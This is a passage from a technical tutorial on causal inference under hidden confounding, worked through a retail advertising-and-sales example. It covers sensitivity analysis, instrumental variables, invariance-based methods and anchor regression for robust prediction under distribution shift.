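Often none of these checks settles the matter. The analyst can then calculate how large the bias would be for a hidden confounder of a given strength. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, use the linear case of the general bias formula given earlier, in which |ρ| = 1:

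|bias| = √[R²(Y~H|X) × R²(X~H) / (1 − R²(X~H))] × sd(Y residual)/sd(X residual)

R²(X~H) is the share of the variance in X that H explains, and R²(Y~H|X) is the share of the naive fit's residual variance that H explains. In the running example these are 1/2 and 2/3, and the ratio of standard deviations is √(3/2), so the bias is 1, as before.

Head office can calculate the ratio √(3/2) from its records but must assume values for the other two quantities. If demand explained 10% of each variance, the bias would be about 0.13. If it explained 30% of each, the bias would be about 0.44, and the structural slope could be as low as 1.56.

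Cinelli and Hazlett summarise such calculations in a robustness value, the share of both variances that a confounder would have to explain to reduce the estimate by a chosen proportion. For the naive slope of 2, this value is about 77% for a reduction to zero and 55% for a reduction by half. Half of the slope is bias, even though the first figure is high. The second figure matters more to the finance director, because advertising loses money if the true slope is 1 or less.

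A robustness value can be low even when there is no confounding. If a lottery set the budgets, there would be no confounding, but the value for a reduction to zero would still be about 12% if each thousand euros of advertising brought in only 200 euros of sales.

Cinelli and Hazlett apply the method to a survey of people from Darfur, in western Sudan, where government aircraft and allied militias attacked villages in 2003 and 2004. After adjustment for village, gender and other characteristics, people who were physically harmed in the attacks scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 index of support for peace. The robustness value was 13.9%. To remove the estimated effect, a confounder that explained all the remaining variance in attitudes would have to explain only 2.2% of the remaining variance in who was harmed.

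To judge whether such a confounder is plausible, they compare it with gender. They argue that bombing within a village was indiscriminate but the militias targeted women for sexual violence, so gender probably predicted harm better than any unmeasured characteristic. A confounder as strong as gender would explain about 12% of the remaining variance in attitudes and 1% of the remaining variance in harm, and adjusting for it would leave 77% of the original estimate. Adjusting for one three times as strong would leave 32%, which would no longer be statistically significant.

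This comparison, called benchmarking, requires some care. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a treatment with no effect, along with one measured and one hidden confounder of identical strength. The regression gave a slope of 0.5, all of it bias. The measured confounder explained a third of the variance in the treatment, and 10% of the variance in the outcome once the treatment was in the regression. An analyst who gave the hidden confounder the same two figures would calculate a corrected slope of about 0.31. But the hidden confounder explained half of the treatment variance left after adjusting for the measured one, and a third of the remaining outcome variance. With these figures, the corrected slope is zero. Cinelli and Hazlett derive formulas for calculating them from the measured confounder's figures.

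Even a correct calculation depends on a judgement about how the hidden confounder compares with the measured one. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that bias from observed variables need not be informative about bias from unobserved ones. Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2022), in *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous*, add that several widely used methods assume the omitted variables are uncorrelated with the measured controls, which is often implausible. Their method allows such correlation. Choosing a weak covariate as the benchmark makes any estimate look safer. For example, if head office used the colour of the shopfront as the benchmark for local demand, it would conclude that its slope was almost free of bias.

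For these reasons, Cinelli and Hazlett reject any universal threshold for an adequate robustness value. They see the analysis as a way to make arguments about confounding more specific, because a critic must propose a confounder strong enough to matter and a defender must explain why none is likely to exist. Such analyses were rare when they wrote. Of 64 articles published in three leading political science journals in 2017 that clearly described a non-experimental strategy for identifying causes, only four included a formal sensitivity analysis.

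### Why a bound on today's bias does not bound tomorrow's

Suppose head office argues convincingly that the bias in its slope is at most 1 in either direction. The structural slope is then between 1 and 3, and this range still holds in a new environment if f stays the same. That helps the finance director, but the planner needs to know how well the old line will predict abroad. This also depends on the bias there, and both the confounder link and the confounder effect may have changed. For example, the home records can't rule out that the variance of demand abroad is 4 and each unit of demand adds 4 to sales. The bias would then be 4 × 4/5 = 3.2, and the best slope for prediction would be 4.2.

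A bound on future error therefore needs an explicit assumption about the cases the analyst has not seen. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, make such assumptions for credit scores, where a bank observes defaults only among applicants who received a loan. They assume a limit on how much the default rate can differ between applicants with and without loans who have the same recorded characteristics, and derive upper and lower bounds on a score's error over all applicants. In data from a large Australian bank, a score appeared more accurate for higher-income applicants when the analysis ignored confounding. They report how much confounding would be enough to make that difference disappear.

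The planner could similarly assume that the bias in the slope abroad will be at most 1 in either direction. The biases at home and abroad could then differ by up to 2. With a budget variance of 2, the naive line's MSE could exceed the lowest possible MSE by up to 2² × 2 = 8. It does so by exactly 8 when the link is reversed, where the naive line's MSE is 11 and the lowest possible is 3.

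## Estimating the structural function from instruments or several environments

A sensitivity analysis gives head office only a range for the structural slope. To estimate the slope itself, the analyst needs differences in budgets that are unrelated to demand, and the lottery for advertising vouchers creates them. An earlier section showed that adding the vouchers to the regression as a control makes the bias worse, so the analyst has to use them differently.

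### An instrument in the running example

Suppose half of the shops win a voucher worth two thousand euros and the others get nothing. Let A be the voucher's value minus the average of one thousand euros, measured in thousands, so A is +1 or −1. As before, X = A + H + V and Y = X + 2H + E. A is an instrument if it affects X, is independent of the disturbance U, and affects Y only through X.

Head office can see in its records that winners have larger budgets. The lottery makes the vouchers independent of demand and weather. But it doesn't ensure that a voucher affects sales only through the budget. If the voucher comes with a compulsory price cut, for example, the price cut also affects sales.

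When there is no lottery, analysts look for something that works like one. In 1928 the economist Philip Wright wanted to separate the supply of butter from the demand for it, both of which affect its price. He used rainfall, which makes grass grow and so increases the supply of milk and butter, but has little to do with how much butter people want.

The naive regression of Y on X now has a slope of 5/3. To use the instrument, compare the winners with the other shops. Winners spend two thousand euros more on average, and they also sell two thousand euros more on average. Demand is the same on average in both groups, so only the extra advertising can explain the extra sales:

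(E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = −1])/(E[X | A = 1] − E[X | A = −1]) = 2/2 = 1

This ratio of differences equals the structural slope, but it is less precise than the naive slope because it does not use the variation in budgets within each group. With 100 shop-weeks, its 95% confidence interval typically runs from about 0.56 to 1.44. The naive interval, from about 1.45 to 1.88, is about half as wide but does not contain the structural slope.

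### Two-stage least squares and the control function

Two-stage least squares extends the ratio to instruments with many values, several instruments, and regressions with measured controls. The first stage regresses X on A. In the example, the fitted budget is A, the part of the budget that the lottery explains. The second stage regresses Y on the fitted budget, and the slope is again 1. Measured controls go into both stages. The method requires at least as many instruments as confounded covariates.

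Running the second stage by hand gives the right slope but the wrong standard error. The standard error should be based on Y − X, which has variance 5, but ordinary regression software would use Y minus the fitted budget, which has variance 11. Programs written for two-stage least squares correct this.

The control function method keeps the part of the budget that two-stage least squares throws away. The analyst regresses X on A, saves the residual R = X − A = H + V, and regresses Y on both X and R. Given R, the best guess of demand is R/2, so

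E[Y | X, R] = X + 2 × R/2 = X + R

Both coefficients are 1, and the one on X is the structural slope. The earlier regression of Y on X and A gave the same prediction, since 2X − A = X + R, but its coefficient on X has a different meaning. Among shops with the same voucher, budgets differ because managers made different decisions in response to demand, whereas among shops with the same R, budgets differ only because some shops won the lottery.

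With a linear first stage and a linear outcome equation, the two methods give the same estimate. The control function is more convenient when f is curved, because the analyst can fit a flexible function of X plus a flexible function of R by ordinary regression. But it needs the stronger assumption that the average disturbance at a given R does not depend on the voucher. This would fail if, for instance, winning the voucher made managers less attentive to demand. *Boosted Control Functions* (2023) uses the same idea to build a prediction rule that is worst-case optimal under shifts caused by outside variables, even when the data cannot identify f.

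### Comparing the naive and instrumental estimates

In the example, the naive slope exceeds the instrumental one by 2/3. If the instrument is valid and f is a straight line, a gap too large to be due to chance is evidence of confounding. An easy form of the Durbin–Wu–Hausman test checks whether the coefficient on R is zero, as it would be if budgets were unrelated to U. With 100 shop-weeks, its standard error is about 0.21, so a coefficient of 1 is nearly five standard errors from zero.

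The naive and instrumental slopes can differ even without hidden demand, either because vouchers affect sales directly or because f is curved. If f is curved, the naive line and the instrumental ratio average the slope of f over different budgets.

The effect of advertising may also vary between shops, which the model Y = f(X) + U rules out. Suppose an extra thousand euros of advertising brings in 1,500 euros of sales in tourist towns and 500 elsewhere, and half of the shops are in tourist towns. If managers there cut their own spending by the value of any voucher, the lottery doesn't change their budgets. The instrumental estimate is 0.5 euros of sales per euro of advertising, although the average over the chain is 1. Economists call the effect in the shops that respond a local average treatment effect. It would be the right number for deciding whether to issue more vouchers, but not for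 setting every shop's budget from head office.

If the test finds no significant gap, the instrument may simply be too weak to show one.

### Weak instruments and direct effects

Let the voucher's effect on the budget be π instead of 1, perhaps because most managers forget to redeem it:

X = πA + H + V

In large samples, the standard error of the instrumental slope is √(5/n)/π, where n is the number of shop-weeks. With π = 0.1, the analyst needs 10,000 shop-weeks to match the precision of a full-strength voucher with 100.

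In small samples the problem is worse than that formula suggests. With π = 0.1 and 100 shop-weeks, winners' budgets are higher by only 0.2 on average, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.28. In roughly a quarter of samples, the winners' average budget would be lower than the others', giving the denominator of the ratio the wrong sign. In other samples the denominator would be close to zero and the estimate would be enormous. If the voucher had no effect and all variables were normal, the estimates would scatter very widely around 2, the naive slope in that case, rather than around the true effect.

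The usual check of an instrument's strength is the first-stage F statistic, which is about nπ²/2 in this example. With 100 shop-weeks, it is about 50 for a full-strength voucher and 0.5 for the weak one. Many economists treat a value below 10 as a warning.

The Anderson–Rubin method gives a confidence interval that remains valid with a weak instrument. For each candidate slope b, the analyst calculates Y − bX and tests whether its average differs between winners and other shops. At the structural slope, Y − bX equals U, which the lottery has balanced, so the test should rarely reject that slope. The interval consists of all the slopes that the test does not reject. With a very weak instrument, it may include every possible slope because the data contain so little information about the slope.

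A direct effect of A on Y causes bias that no sample size removes. If each unit of A also adds d to sales, the instrumental slope is

1 + d/π

With π = 1 and d = −0.5, the instrumental slope is 0.5. With π = 0.1, the same small direct effect gives a slope of −4. For a full-strength voucher (π = 1), the naive slope is 1 + (2 + d)/3, so the instrumental slope is closer to the truth only if d lies between −1/2 and 1. In the earlier example of a voucher with a compulsory price cut, d was −2, so the naive slope happens to be exactly right and the instrumental slope is −1.

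In a linear model, an analyst can't determine d from data on A, X and Y, because there is always some slope b that makes Y − bX uncorrelated with the instrument. An analyst with two instruments can compare the estimates they give. If the estimates differ, at least one instrument is invalid or the effect varies between shops. The estimates may still agree when both instruments have the same flaw, for example if two kinds of voucher both came with the price cut.

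### A curved structural function

If f may have any shape, the analyst can average Y = f(X) + U over the shops with each value of the instrument. The disturbance averages zero in each group, so

E[Y | A] = E[f(X) | A]

The left side is an ordinary regression of sales on vouchers. For the right side, the analyst can use the records to estimate how budgets are distributed at each voucher value. The unknown f is inside the average over that distribution, so the analyst has to solve the equation for it.

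A voucher with two values gives only two equations. The structural function f(x) = x satisfies them, but so does x + c(x² − 3) for any number c, because X² averages 3 among both winners and non-winners. The earlier estimate of 1 therefore relied on assuming that f is a straight line. Baquet and Van Bever (2026), in *Nonparametric Instrumental Kernel Regression*, describe the general problem, in which the equation can have many solutions, for example when X has more possible values than the instrument.

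More voucher values help, but they leave a second difficulty. Let voucher values follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and let H and V be normal too. Shops with voucher a then have budgets spread around a with variance 2, so E[Y | A = a] is a blurred version of f. If f contains a wave sin(ωx), the wave appears in E[Y | A = a] as

e^(−ω²) × sin(ωa)

A wave in f with ω = 1 keeps 37% of its height in E[Y | A], and one with ω = 2 keeps less than 2%. A wave with ω = 3, which repeats every 2,100 euros of budget, keeps about 1/8,100. To reverse the blurring, the analyst must multiply that wave's height by about 8,100, so a one-euro error in its height in E[Y | A] becomes an error of about 8,100 euros in f.

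Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed. *Penalized GMM Framework for Inference on Functionals of Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Estimators* (2026) explains that accurate estimates of E[Y | A] and the distribution of X given A do not guarantee an accurate solution when they are put into the equation. The standard remedy is regularisation, which restricts f or penalises complicated shapes so that the estimate leaves out detail the data cannot support. Even then, the estimates converge more slowly than in ordinary regression.

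The main estimators differ in how they represent f and where they regularise.

| Estimator | What it solves | What keeps the estimate stable |
|---|---|---|
| Series | Two-stage least squares with several fixed functions of X as covariates | A small number of functions |
| Kernel | Predicts features of X from A, then fits Y to the predicted features | Penalties in both stages |
| Two-stage neural network | The same two steps, with features that the networks learn | Limits on the networks and their weights |
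| Min–max | Finds an f for which no allowed function of A is related to Y − f(X) | Limits on f and on the functions of A |

A series estimator might use X, X² and X³. The first stage has to predict each of them separately from A. In the normal example, the average of X³ at voucher a is a³ + 6a, but predicting X and then cubing the prediction gives only a³. If f(x) = x + cx³, this mistake produces a linear coefficient of 1 + 6c instead of 1.

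Kernel estimators do not require choosing the functions in advance. A kernel is a formula for how similar two budgets are, and the estimate of f is a weighted sum of similarity curves centred on observed budgets. The estimator of Baquet and Van Bever first uses the instrument to predict the whole set of similarities, then regresses the outcome on those predictions. If several functions of the allowed kind satisfy the equation, it converges to the one with the smallest norm, a measure of size and roughness. With a two-valued voucher, the choice of kernel alone would determine how curved the estimate of f is, because the records fit every value of c equally well.

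Two-stage neural methods replace fixed similarities with learned features, which is useful when X is an image or text. Min–max methods estimate f directly by training two models together. One fits f, and the other is trained to find a function of the instrument that is still related to Y − f(X). Training continues until the second model finds no strong relationship. These methods can be hard to train because the two models have opposing objectives.

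According to Baquet and Van Bever, theorists have shown that the two-stage kernel and neural methods are minimax-optimal, meaning that under the stated assumptions no estimator converges faster in the worst case. Even the best rate may be very slow. For severely ill-posed problems, which include the normal example above, Baquet and Van Bever's error bounds shrink only logarithmically with the sample size. An error proportional to 1/log n, for example, only halves when the sample grows from a thousand cases to a million. Baquet and Van Bever also cover the case where f lies outside the kernel's class of functions, for which they know of no earlier consistency results.

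The difficulty of the problem depends on how much the instrument determines X. *Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Regression with Observed Covariates* (2025) measures this in settings with observed controls. At one extreme, X is unconfounded and can act as its own instrument, so there is no blurring and the problem becomes ordinary regression.

Often the user needs only a summary of f. The finance director needs the average effect of an extra thousand euros, which may be much easier to estimate than the whole curve. *Penalized GMM Framework for Inference on Functionals of Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Estimators* develops inference for such summaries. It also notes that averaging an estimate over X at each value of the instrument can give a result that converges quickly to the same average of f, even when the estimate itself converges slowly to f. *Nonparametric Instrumental Variable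 Analysis Without Structural Equations* (2026) extends inference on summaries to equations that no f solves exactly, which can happen when the instrument affects Y directly. The intervals then describe an approximate solution, which may not have a causal meaning.

### Invariant causal prediction

Suppose there has never been a lottery and head office has only records from several regions. The region label would be an instrument if average budgets differed between regions but U had the same average everywhere. It is rarely safe to assume that U's average is the same. If regions differ only in average demand, the ratio of differences gives 3.

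Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use several environments to look for the direct causes of Y. If X contains all the direct causes, the distribution of Y given those causes is the same in every environment, as long as nobody intervenes on Y. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests every subset of the covariates for this property and reports the variables common to all the subsets that pass. With a chosen probability such as 95%, the reported list contains only direct causes, though it may be incomplete or empty. The analyst does not need to know what differs between the environments.

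Suppose that demand did not affect sales, so Y = X + E, that head office also recorded each manager's sales bonus, and that the spread of budgets and the rules for bonuses both differed between regions. The distribution of sales given the budget would be the same in every region. The distribution of sales given the bonus, given both variables, or given neither would differ between regions. The method would correctly report the budget alone.

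Patel (2026) shows in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that, when there is no hidden confounding, the subsets that pass are exactly those that contain every direct cause of Y and none of its consequences. This holds provided the environments disturb the consequences of Y enough that any subset including one fails, and disturb the direct causes enough that any subset omitting one fails. A passing subset can always include harmless extra variables, so the direct causes are the smallest subset that passes but not the only one.

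These results assume perfect knowledge of the distributions, and the tests can be poor. In Patel's simulations, two natural tests with a nominal error rate of 5% rejected truly invariant subsets 49% and 100% of the time. Tests can also miss real differences. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, construct two environments where a covariate's slope is 0.2 in one and 0.8 in the other. A pooled line with slope 0.5 leaves residuals with the same distribution in both, so the original test accepts the covariate. The method reports only variables common to all accepted subsets, so this mistake makes it report nothing instead of the true cause. Their alternative compares the slopes as well as the errors, and its optimisation method avoids trying every subset, of which there are more than a million with 20 covariates.

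Hidden confounding can make invariant causal prediction reject every subset of covariates. Suppose we add a second region to the original records, without vouchers, and managers' whims vary more there, so that V has variance 3 instead of 1. Demand, customers and advertising are the same in both regions. The naive slope is 2 in the first region and 1.5 in the second, so the distribution of sales given the budget is not invariant. The variance of sales is 11 in the first region and 13 in the second, so the subset with no covariates fails too. The method therefore rejects both subsets, which at least shows the analyst that an assumption is wrong.

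Environments have to come from outside changes, because the invariance test can miss confounding when they are badly chosen. If all variables are normally distributed and the analyst creates two environments by sorting shop-weeks into small and large budgets, then sales given the budget follow the naive line with slope 2 in both groups. The budget passes the test even though this slope is biased.

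In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks with invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a representation of the covariates from which the same prediction rule is optimal in every environment. According to Zhang and colleagues, it does not generally recover the direct causes even in linear models, and its results can be sensitive to starting values and tuning. Patel adds that its gains over ordinary training have often failed to replicate. With slopes of 2 and 1.5, the only linear representation that satisfies the method's condition does not use the budget.

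### Residual moments

In the two regions above, something does stay constant. The disturbance U is 2H + E in both, and the extra variation in budgets is unrelated to it, so Cov(X, U) is 2 in both. At the structural slope, Y − bX equals U. This suggests looking for the b that makes

Cov_e(X, Y − bX)

equal in all environments. Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, build an estimator on this condition. Ordinary least squares chooses b to make the covariance zero, which is wrong if there is confounding. The new condition lets it take any value, as long as the value is the same everywhere.

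The added noise, with variance 2, raises Var(X) from 2 to 4 and Cov(X, Y) from 4 to 6. Setting the two covariances equal gives

4 − 2b = 6 − 4b

and b = 1, the structural slope. Another way to write the answer is (6 − 4)/(4 − 2), a ratio of differences like the instrumental one, but with variances and covariances in place of averages. The average budget is the same in both regions, so using the region label as an instrument would mean dividing zero by zero. The price is precision: with 100 shop-weeks from each region, a typical 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.6.

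The method can work with only two environments for any number of covariates, while two-stage least squares would need an instrument for each confounded one. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that if one environment is undisturbed, the data identify all the coefficients if and only if every covariate receives some outside variation in at least one other environment. This result also requires that the disturbances within an environment are not perfectly dependent on one another. Random errors in recording X do no harm if they are equally large in every environment, because they cancel when the analyst subtracts one environment's variance from another's.

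But everything depends on Cov(X, U) being constant, a condition that Rothenhäusler and colleagues themselves call "crucial". If it changes, the estimate with one covariate becomes

1 + (change in Cov(X, U))/(change in Var(X))

The table compares the original region with several possible second regions. In the original region, Var(X) is 2 and Cov(X, Y) is 4, so the naive slope is 2.

| Second region | Var(X) | Cov(X, Y) | Naive slope there | Residual-moment estimate |
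|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra independent noise in budgets | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| The same noise, and the link reversed | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Lottery sets budgets, with variance 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Demand has variance 3 | 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Confounder effect is 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 | None |

When the link reverses, the estimate is −1, so advertising appears to reduce sales. That is further from the truth than the naive slope in either region. In the lottery row, a plain regression within the second region would give exactly the right answer, but the residual-moment method gives 0 because it assumes that both regions have the same confounding.

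With only two regions and one covariate, a solution exists whenever the variances of X differ, so the analyst would see no sign of a problem in the calculation. A third region provides a check. Suppose its budgets have independent extra noise of variance 4, giving Var(X) = 6 and Cov(X, Y) = 8. Comparing it with the original region gives a slope of 1, and comparing it with the reversed region gives 3. The three pairs therefore give −1, 1 and 3, so something must be wrong, but the analyst cannot tell from these numbers alone which region is responsible.

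The method therefore suits a planner who thinks managers' whims vary more in some regions but their response to demand is the same everywhere, and not one who wanted f out of concern that the confounding itself might change. Zhang and colleagues similarly object that methods of this kind, though they allow for hidden confounding, need a linear model of the whole system and assume that environments differ only through added disturbances.

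### When invariance identifies f

Researchers proved several identification results in 2026. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) shows that a base environment and two others are enough to determine the whole causal graph and the functions that generate the data. The result holds for any system that has no cycles and in which each set of recorded values corresponds to exactly one set of noise values. The running example does not meet the second condition, because three independent quantities, H, V and E, produce only two recorded ones, budget and sales. Many different combinations of H, V and E, in busy weeks and quiet ones, could produce the same budget and sales.

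Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, conclude that the structural equation remains invariant when there are hidden confounders. The function f and the distribution of U are the same in every environment, but U is not independent of X. They call this weak invariance, following earlier work. It does not by itself provide a way to find f, and they still use instruments to identify the effects of confounded covariates. In a simulation with eight covariates and five hidden variables, their procedure with instruments found the correct direct causes of two outcomes in 92% of runs, while the version that ignores confounding did so in 18%.

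Recorded environments are sometimes unnecessary. In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) reweight data from one environment according to the predicted outcome. They look for a prediction rule whose MSE does not change under this reweighting, meaning that its average squared error is the same at every predicted value. The structural function has this property if U is independent of f(X), and under an additional condition, it is the best predictor among all rules with this property.

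Their assumption allows some hidden confounding when there are several covariates, but none when there is only one and f is a straight line. In the normal version of the running example, the naive line passes because its average squared error is 3 at every prediction. The structural line fails because its average squared error is 3 + x² at budget x. The method would therefore choose the naive line, which is also the better predictor in that environment.

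Schur and colleagues give the result most relevant to changing confounding. Their method, outstrumental variable regression, can use a change in the confounder effect, which the residual-moment method can't, as the last row of the table shows. The analyst starts from the contrast described earlier, the difference between the functions fitted in different environments, and then regresses Y on X while holding the contrast and the environment fixed.

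To see why this can work, suppose managers advertise unusually much in some busy weeks and unusually little in others, so that expected demand is the same at budget x as at −x. A unit of demand adds 2 to sales in one region and 1 in another. By comparing the regions, the analyst can learn that expected demand is the same at budgets of 1 and −1. Within either region, demand then contributes equally to expected sales at these two budgets, so the difference of 2 in expected sales is due to the budget alone, and the slope is 2/2 = 1.

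Schur and colleagues prove that the method identifies the slope if the contrast determines the bias and X still varies among cases with the same contrast. The analyst can check the records for this variation, but must argue from knowledge of the setting that the contrast determines the bias. If it does so only approximately, the error in the slope is at most the size of the unexplained bias divided by the standard deviation of X that remains after adjustment. With several covariates, the relevant standard deviation is the one in the direction where least variation remains.

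In the running example, the contrast is x/2, so holding it fixed means comparing shops with identical budgets, which leaves no variation in the budget. The same happens whenever expected demand rises steadily with the budget, which is the most natural pattern for a chain whose managers spend more when they expect a busy week.

Sampling error can cause the same problem even when the true contrast is useful. If the true contrast is zero everywhere but the estimated one has even a slight slope, holding the estimate fixed removes all the variation in X. Schur and colleagues therefore add random noise to the estimated contrast, in proportion to its uncertainty, before adjusting for it. They prove that under further conditions the resulting estimate converges to the structural slope as the sample grows.

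## Trading some accuracy for protection against shifts

Instruments and residual moments are used to estimate the structural slope of 1, however much this reduces predictive accuracy. The planner may not need that slope if budgets can move only by a limited amount, because the worst-case optimal slope then lies between the naive and the structural one, as an earlier section showed. That calculation used the equations of the running example, which head office does not have. Anchor regression and two newer methods are designed to find similar compromises using only data.

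### Anchor regression

An anchor is a measured outside source of variation, such as a date, a batch number or a region label. Unlike an instrument, it may affect Y or the hidden confounder directly. The lottery vouchers can serve as an anchor, with A = +1 for winners and −1 for the other shops. As before, X = A + H + V and Y = X + 2H + E, and the naive slope is 5/3.

For any slope b, a shop's error Y − bX has two parts. The first is the part the anchor predicts, which is the average error in the shop's group (winners or the other shops). The second is the difference between the shop's own error and that average. In the example, the first part is (1 − b)A, because a voucher raises sales by as much as it raises the budget, while the line predicts that sales rise by b times the increase in the budget.

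Ordinary least squares minimises the sum of the two mean squares. Rothenhäusler and colleagues multiply the first by a number γ, which from here on is a tuning parameter and not the confounder's coefficient. In the example, the penalised loss is

(3 − b)² + (b − 1)² + 1 + γ(b − 1)²

where the first three terms come from the variation within groups. The slope that minimises it is

b = 1 + 2/(2 + γ)

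With γ = 0, the slope is 2, the same as when the analyst adds the vouchers as a control. With γ = 1, it is the naive slope, 5/3, and with γ = 5, it is 9/7, or about 1.29. As γ grows, the slope approaches 1, the two-stage least squares estimate.

The calculation needs only ordinary regression software. The analyst centres X and Y so that each averages zero, then splits each into its group average and the deviation from it. The analyst multiplies the group averages by √γ, adds the deviations back, and runs least squares on the result. With γ = 5, winners' average budget goes from 1 to about 2.24, so the regression uses an exaggerated version of the difference the vouchers made. The standard errors the software reports for this regression are not valid. If some groups are much smaller than others, Rothenhäusler and colleagues usually advise giving every group equal weight in the penalty, since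 otherwise a few large groups can dominate it. When there are more covariates than cases, they add a LASSO penalty.

### What the penalty protects against

Suppose the head office abroad runs no lottery and gives every shop the same top-up t, so that X = t + H + V. A line with slope b then has the MSE

(3 − b)² + (b − 1)² + 1 + t²(b − 1)²

This is the penalised loss with t² in place of γ. The penalised loss is therefore the line's largest MSE for t between −√γ and √γ, and minimising it gives the line with the smallest worst-case MSE over that range.

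Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, for linear systems with any number of covariates, anchors and hidden variables, the penalised loss equals the worst MSE over a set of shifts. These shifts move the system in the directions the anchor moved it during training, and their squared size is at most γ times the mean square of the anchor's shifts. Least squares is the case γ = 1, so it is already worst-case optimal for such shifts up to the size of those in the training data.

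The table gives the MSE of four lines at different top-ups.

| Top-up t | γ = 0, slope 2 | γ = 1 (naive), slope 5/3 | γ = 5, slope 9/7 | Structural, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 4.35 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 7.22 | 4.76 | 5 |
| 4 | 19 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5 |

The naive line has an MSE of 3.22 + 0.44t², and the line with γ = 5 has an MSE of 4.02 + 0.08t². The naive line has a lower MSE than the structural line until t reaches 2. The line with γ = 5 has a lower MSE than the structural line until t reaches about 3.5, although it is worst-case optimal only for top-ups up to √5, or about 2.24. In general, the line for a given γ has the same MSE as the structural line when t = √(2 + 2γ).

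The protection reduces accuracy when budgets hardly move, and the naive line predicts better than the line with γ = 5 for any top-up below about 1.5. Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the method with t = 1.8, where the naive line has an MSE of 4.66 and the structural line has an MSE of 5. The best choice for that t is γ = 1.8² = 3.24, which gives an MSE of 4.24.

The penalty can also be interpreted without a causal model. Suppose voucher values are normally distributed, like everything else in the example. Each voucher value has its own MSE, and the analyst might want to keep that MSE low for all but the most extreme 5% of values. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that anchor regression does this if γ is the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, about 3.84. The slope is then about 1.34.

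### When the anchor is not an instrument

In the earlier example of the voucher with a compulsory price cut, the voucher directly lowers sales by 2 per unit of A. As γ grows, the anchor regression slope approaches the instrumental slope of −1, which is a badly wrong estimate of advertising's effect. But if the head office abroad hands out larger vouchers of the same kind, each extra thousand euros raises the budget by a thousand and lowers sales by a thousand, so a line with slope −1 predicts the change in sales correctly.

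Theorem 1 covers such cases because it concerns prediction and allows the anchor to affect Y directly. For the same reason, a large γ gives the finance director a usable slope only if the anchor is also an instrument.

### Choosing γ

A planner who can bound future shifts can calculate γ directly. If top-ups abroad will not exceed three thousand euros, for instance, γ is 9 and the slope is about 1.18.

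Without such a limit, the analyst can choose γ by cross-validation. A random hold-out sample would select γ = 1 or close to it, because the sample comes from the training environment, so Rothenhäusler and colleagues leave out whole levels of the anchor, such as all the records from certain days. The analyst chooses a percentile, say the 90th, fits the regression for a range of values of γ, and calculates the MSE separately for each left-out level. The analyst then picks the γ with the lowest 90th percentile of those errors. This requires many levels. With only two voucher values, leaving one out would remove all variation in the anchor, which the penalty depends on.

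They tried this on 17,379 hourly counts of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. The covariates were temperature, how warm it felt, humidity and wind speed, and each day was a level of the anchor. They divided the two years into five consecutive blocks, trained on four and tested on the one left out. For the 90th percentile of the daily errors, the best γ was about 2, which reduced that percentile by 10% compared with least squares. For the 5th percentile, the best γ was about 0.35, so an analyst who cared mostly about days with small errors would choose less protection than least squares gives. They compared values of γ on the same left-out blocks they used to measure the improvement, so the 10% is probably a little too high.

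The procedure assumes that future environments will differ from the training data in much the same way as the training environments differ from one another. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against making γ as large as possible, because the direction and strength of the shifts usually change somewhat.

### Anchor stability

How much the slope changes with γ is also informative. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call the coefficients anchor stable if they are the same for every γ. Comparing the two extremes is enough to check this, because if the coefficients at γ = 0 equal those in the limit of large γ, they are the same for every γ in between.

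In the running example, the slope falls from 2 to 1, so it is not anchor stable. If demand had no effect on sales, the slope would be 1 for every γ. Anchor stability implies that there is no hidden confounding and that the coefficients are causal effects, provided that the system is linear and has no feedback loops, an anchor acts directly on every covariate, and effects do not cancel exactly.

The condition about cancelling is needed because a slope can be the same for every γ without being causal. Suppose the vouchers raise sales directly by 1 per unit, perhaps because they come with a window display. The regression slope is then 2 for every γ, because the vouchers' direct effect happens to equal the bias from demand. The structural slope is still 1, and demand still confounds it. The slope of 2 still forecasts well, since its MSE is 3 however large the vouchers are. Rothenhäusler and colleagues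 prove that anchor-stable coefficients always have this property for shifts in the anchor's directions, whether or not the coefficients are causal.

Exact equality is unlikely in real data, so they used a weaker version to rank associations between genes. Their data covered 12,948 genes in 13 human tissues. A LASSO regression fitted on part of one tissue's data had an average R² of 0.37 on the rest of that tissue's data, but slightly below zero on another tissue. For each of 200 randomly chosen target genes, they ranked the other genes by the smallest size that each coefficient took as γ went from 0 to 1. The anchors were measured sources of variation such as sex, genotyping platform and statistical summaries of the samples. Their top 20 associations reappeared in other tissues more often than the top 20 from the LASSO.

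### Boosted control functions

Anchor regression fits straight lines. Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggest replacing the line with a flexible function, but only conjecture that this would give similar protection. *Boosted Control Functions* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) provides a worst-case guarantee for curved functions. It also covers the case where outside variables move some covariates but not others, so the data may not determine f.

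In the paper's model, measured outside variables affect the covariates and are independent of everything hidden. New environments differ from the old one only in the distribution of these outside variables.

A second covariate in the chain shows why f need not be known. Suppose head office also records staff hours S. Managers bring in more staff when they expect a busy week, so S = H + W, where W is independent noise with variance 1. Each unit of staff hours adds θ to sales:

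Y = X + θS + 2H + E

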